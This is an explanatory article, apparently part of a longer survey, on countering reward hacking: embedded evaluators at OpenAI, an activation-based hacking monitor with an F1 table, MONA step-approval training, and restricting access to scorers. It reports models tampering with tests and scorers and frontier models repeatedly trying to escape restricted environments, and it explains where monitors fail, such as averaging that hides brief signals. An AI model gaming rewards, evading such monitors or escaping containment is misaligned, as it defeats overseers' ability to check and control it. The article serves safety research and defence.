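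In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models from inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to training data and to checkpoints of unreleased models. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors, but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

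### Signals from inside the model

A model's internal activations might show reward hacking that isn't visible in its answers. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that reads these activations while a model is writing. They fine-tuned one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then recorded both versions' activations at each token.

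A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, simplified these records. A classifier then learned to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifier's estimates of the probability of hacking over the tokens and the model's last four layers, and flags a response if the average is at least 50%.

Wilhelm and colleagues also tested the monitor on further versions of the model, trained on mixtures of ordinary and hacking examples. They used another model, GPT-4o, to label which responses were hacks. They report the monitor's *F1 score*, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of hacks that it flags. A perfect monitor scores 1.

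| Hacking examples in the fine-tuning data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor worked fairly well on unseen mixtures, including those with only 5% hacking examples. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama but grew towards the end in Qwen, so an overseer who stopped reading early could miss it in Qwen.

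These scores don't show that the monitor could find rare hacks. Suppose half the responses in a test are hacks, and the monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones, for an F1 score of 0.9. If only 1 response in 1,000 is a hack, then out of 100,000 responses the same monitor flags 90 hacks and 9,990 honest responses. More than 99% of its flags are wrong, although the monitor could still help auditors decide where to look first.

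The averaging can also hide a brief signal. If 20 tokens out of 500 have a hacking probability of 95% and the rest have 10%, the average is only 13%, and the monitor raises no alert.

The classifier's labels also record only which version of the model produced a response, not whether the response was a hack, so the classifier may partly be detecting the effects of the fine-tuning. The comparison with GPT-4o's judgements makes it less likely that the classifier detects only these effects, but GPT-4o can also be wrong. Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single set of hacking examples and only a few fairly small models. Since the monitor learned from known hacks, it may also miss unfamiliar ones, which an overseer would most need it to find after a switch.

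Companies have started to use such signals anyway. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI is combining activation classifiers with chain-of-thought monitoring. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process that triggered it.

### Approving steps instead of rewarding outcomes

Some gaming takes several steps, and the early steps raise the reward only later. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and scores 10 points if the program passes. The program has a 50% chance of passing thorough tests and a 100% chance of passing empty ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours empty tests, which earn an average of 10 points, over thorough ones, which earn 5.

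*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes rewarding each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. The success of later steps doesn't affect the reward for earlier ones. If the overseer gives thorough tests 8 points and empty ones 3, the agent learns to write thorough tests, even though its program is more likely to fail them.

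*MONA* argues that an agent trained this way has no reason to learn opaque strategies, because they earn no extra approval. The agent can still game a single step, for example by writing tests that look thorough but check nothing. *MONA* treats this as the easier problem because the overseer has only one step to judge, but that holds only if the overseer can judge the step well. A system that gets better at producing impressive-looking steps could still switch to gaming the approval. The method also doesn't remove habits a model acquired before this training, such as the test-tampering some models learned by imitating another model's solutions.

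An agent trained with *MONA* can plan ahead only as well as its overseer can. Suppose a conventional first step leads to a result worth 10, and a strange one to a result worth 20. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover the better step by trying both. But if the *MONA* overseer gives the conventional step 6 points and the strange one 2, the agent learns the conventional step and gets only half the possible value. The loss is small where people can recognise good intermediate work, but it becomes large when the best strategies would surprise them. Developers can recover some of this value by letting the agent learn from outcomes a few steps ahead, but this makes gaming over those steps possible again.

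### Keeping the scorer out of reach

The most direct way to stop a system from tampering with its scorer is to deny it access to the scorer. *From Rebound to Remedy* found this to be the most effective remedy. Denying access can't stop gaming that doesn't require it, such as writing an answer that sounds better than it is.

Access is also hard to control when the system is good at finding ways around restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company now trains its frontier models in restricted environments on virtual machines, inside a network cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on isolation alone, so it also monitors the models and requires a safety review before each new stage of development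 or use.

### Remedies against the three causes of a sudden switch

| Remedy | Gaming starts to pay better than honest work | A new way of gaming becomes available | Training amplifies rare gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser or penalty for leaving a trusted policy | Limits or delays the switch if the trusted policy rarely games | Works well if the trusted policy never games in this way | Limits how common gaming can become |
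| Held-out measure | Shows the damage after the switch | Shows the damage unless the new method also fools this measure | Shows a decline once gaming is common enough |
| Audit with penalties | Postpones the switch, but must catch more as ability grows | Fails if auditors don't recognise the new method | Can find gaming early if the sample is large enough |
| Activation monitor | May detect gaming that resembles known examples | May miss an unfamiliar method | May help auditors find rare cases, with many false alarms |
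| Approval of each step | Removes the reward for gaming spread over several steps | Helps if the overseer recognises and rejects the new step | Stops later success from reinforcing an earlier dishonest step |
| Restricted access | Prevents tampering, but not gaming that needs no access | Works until the system finds a way around the restriction | Leaves no successful tampering to amplify |
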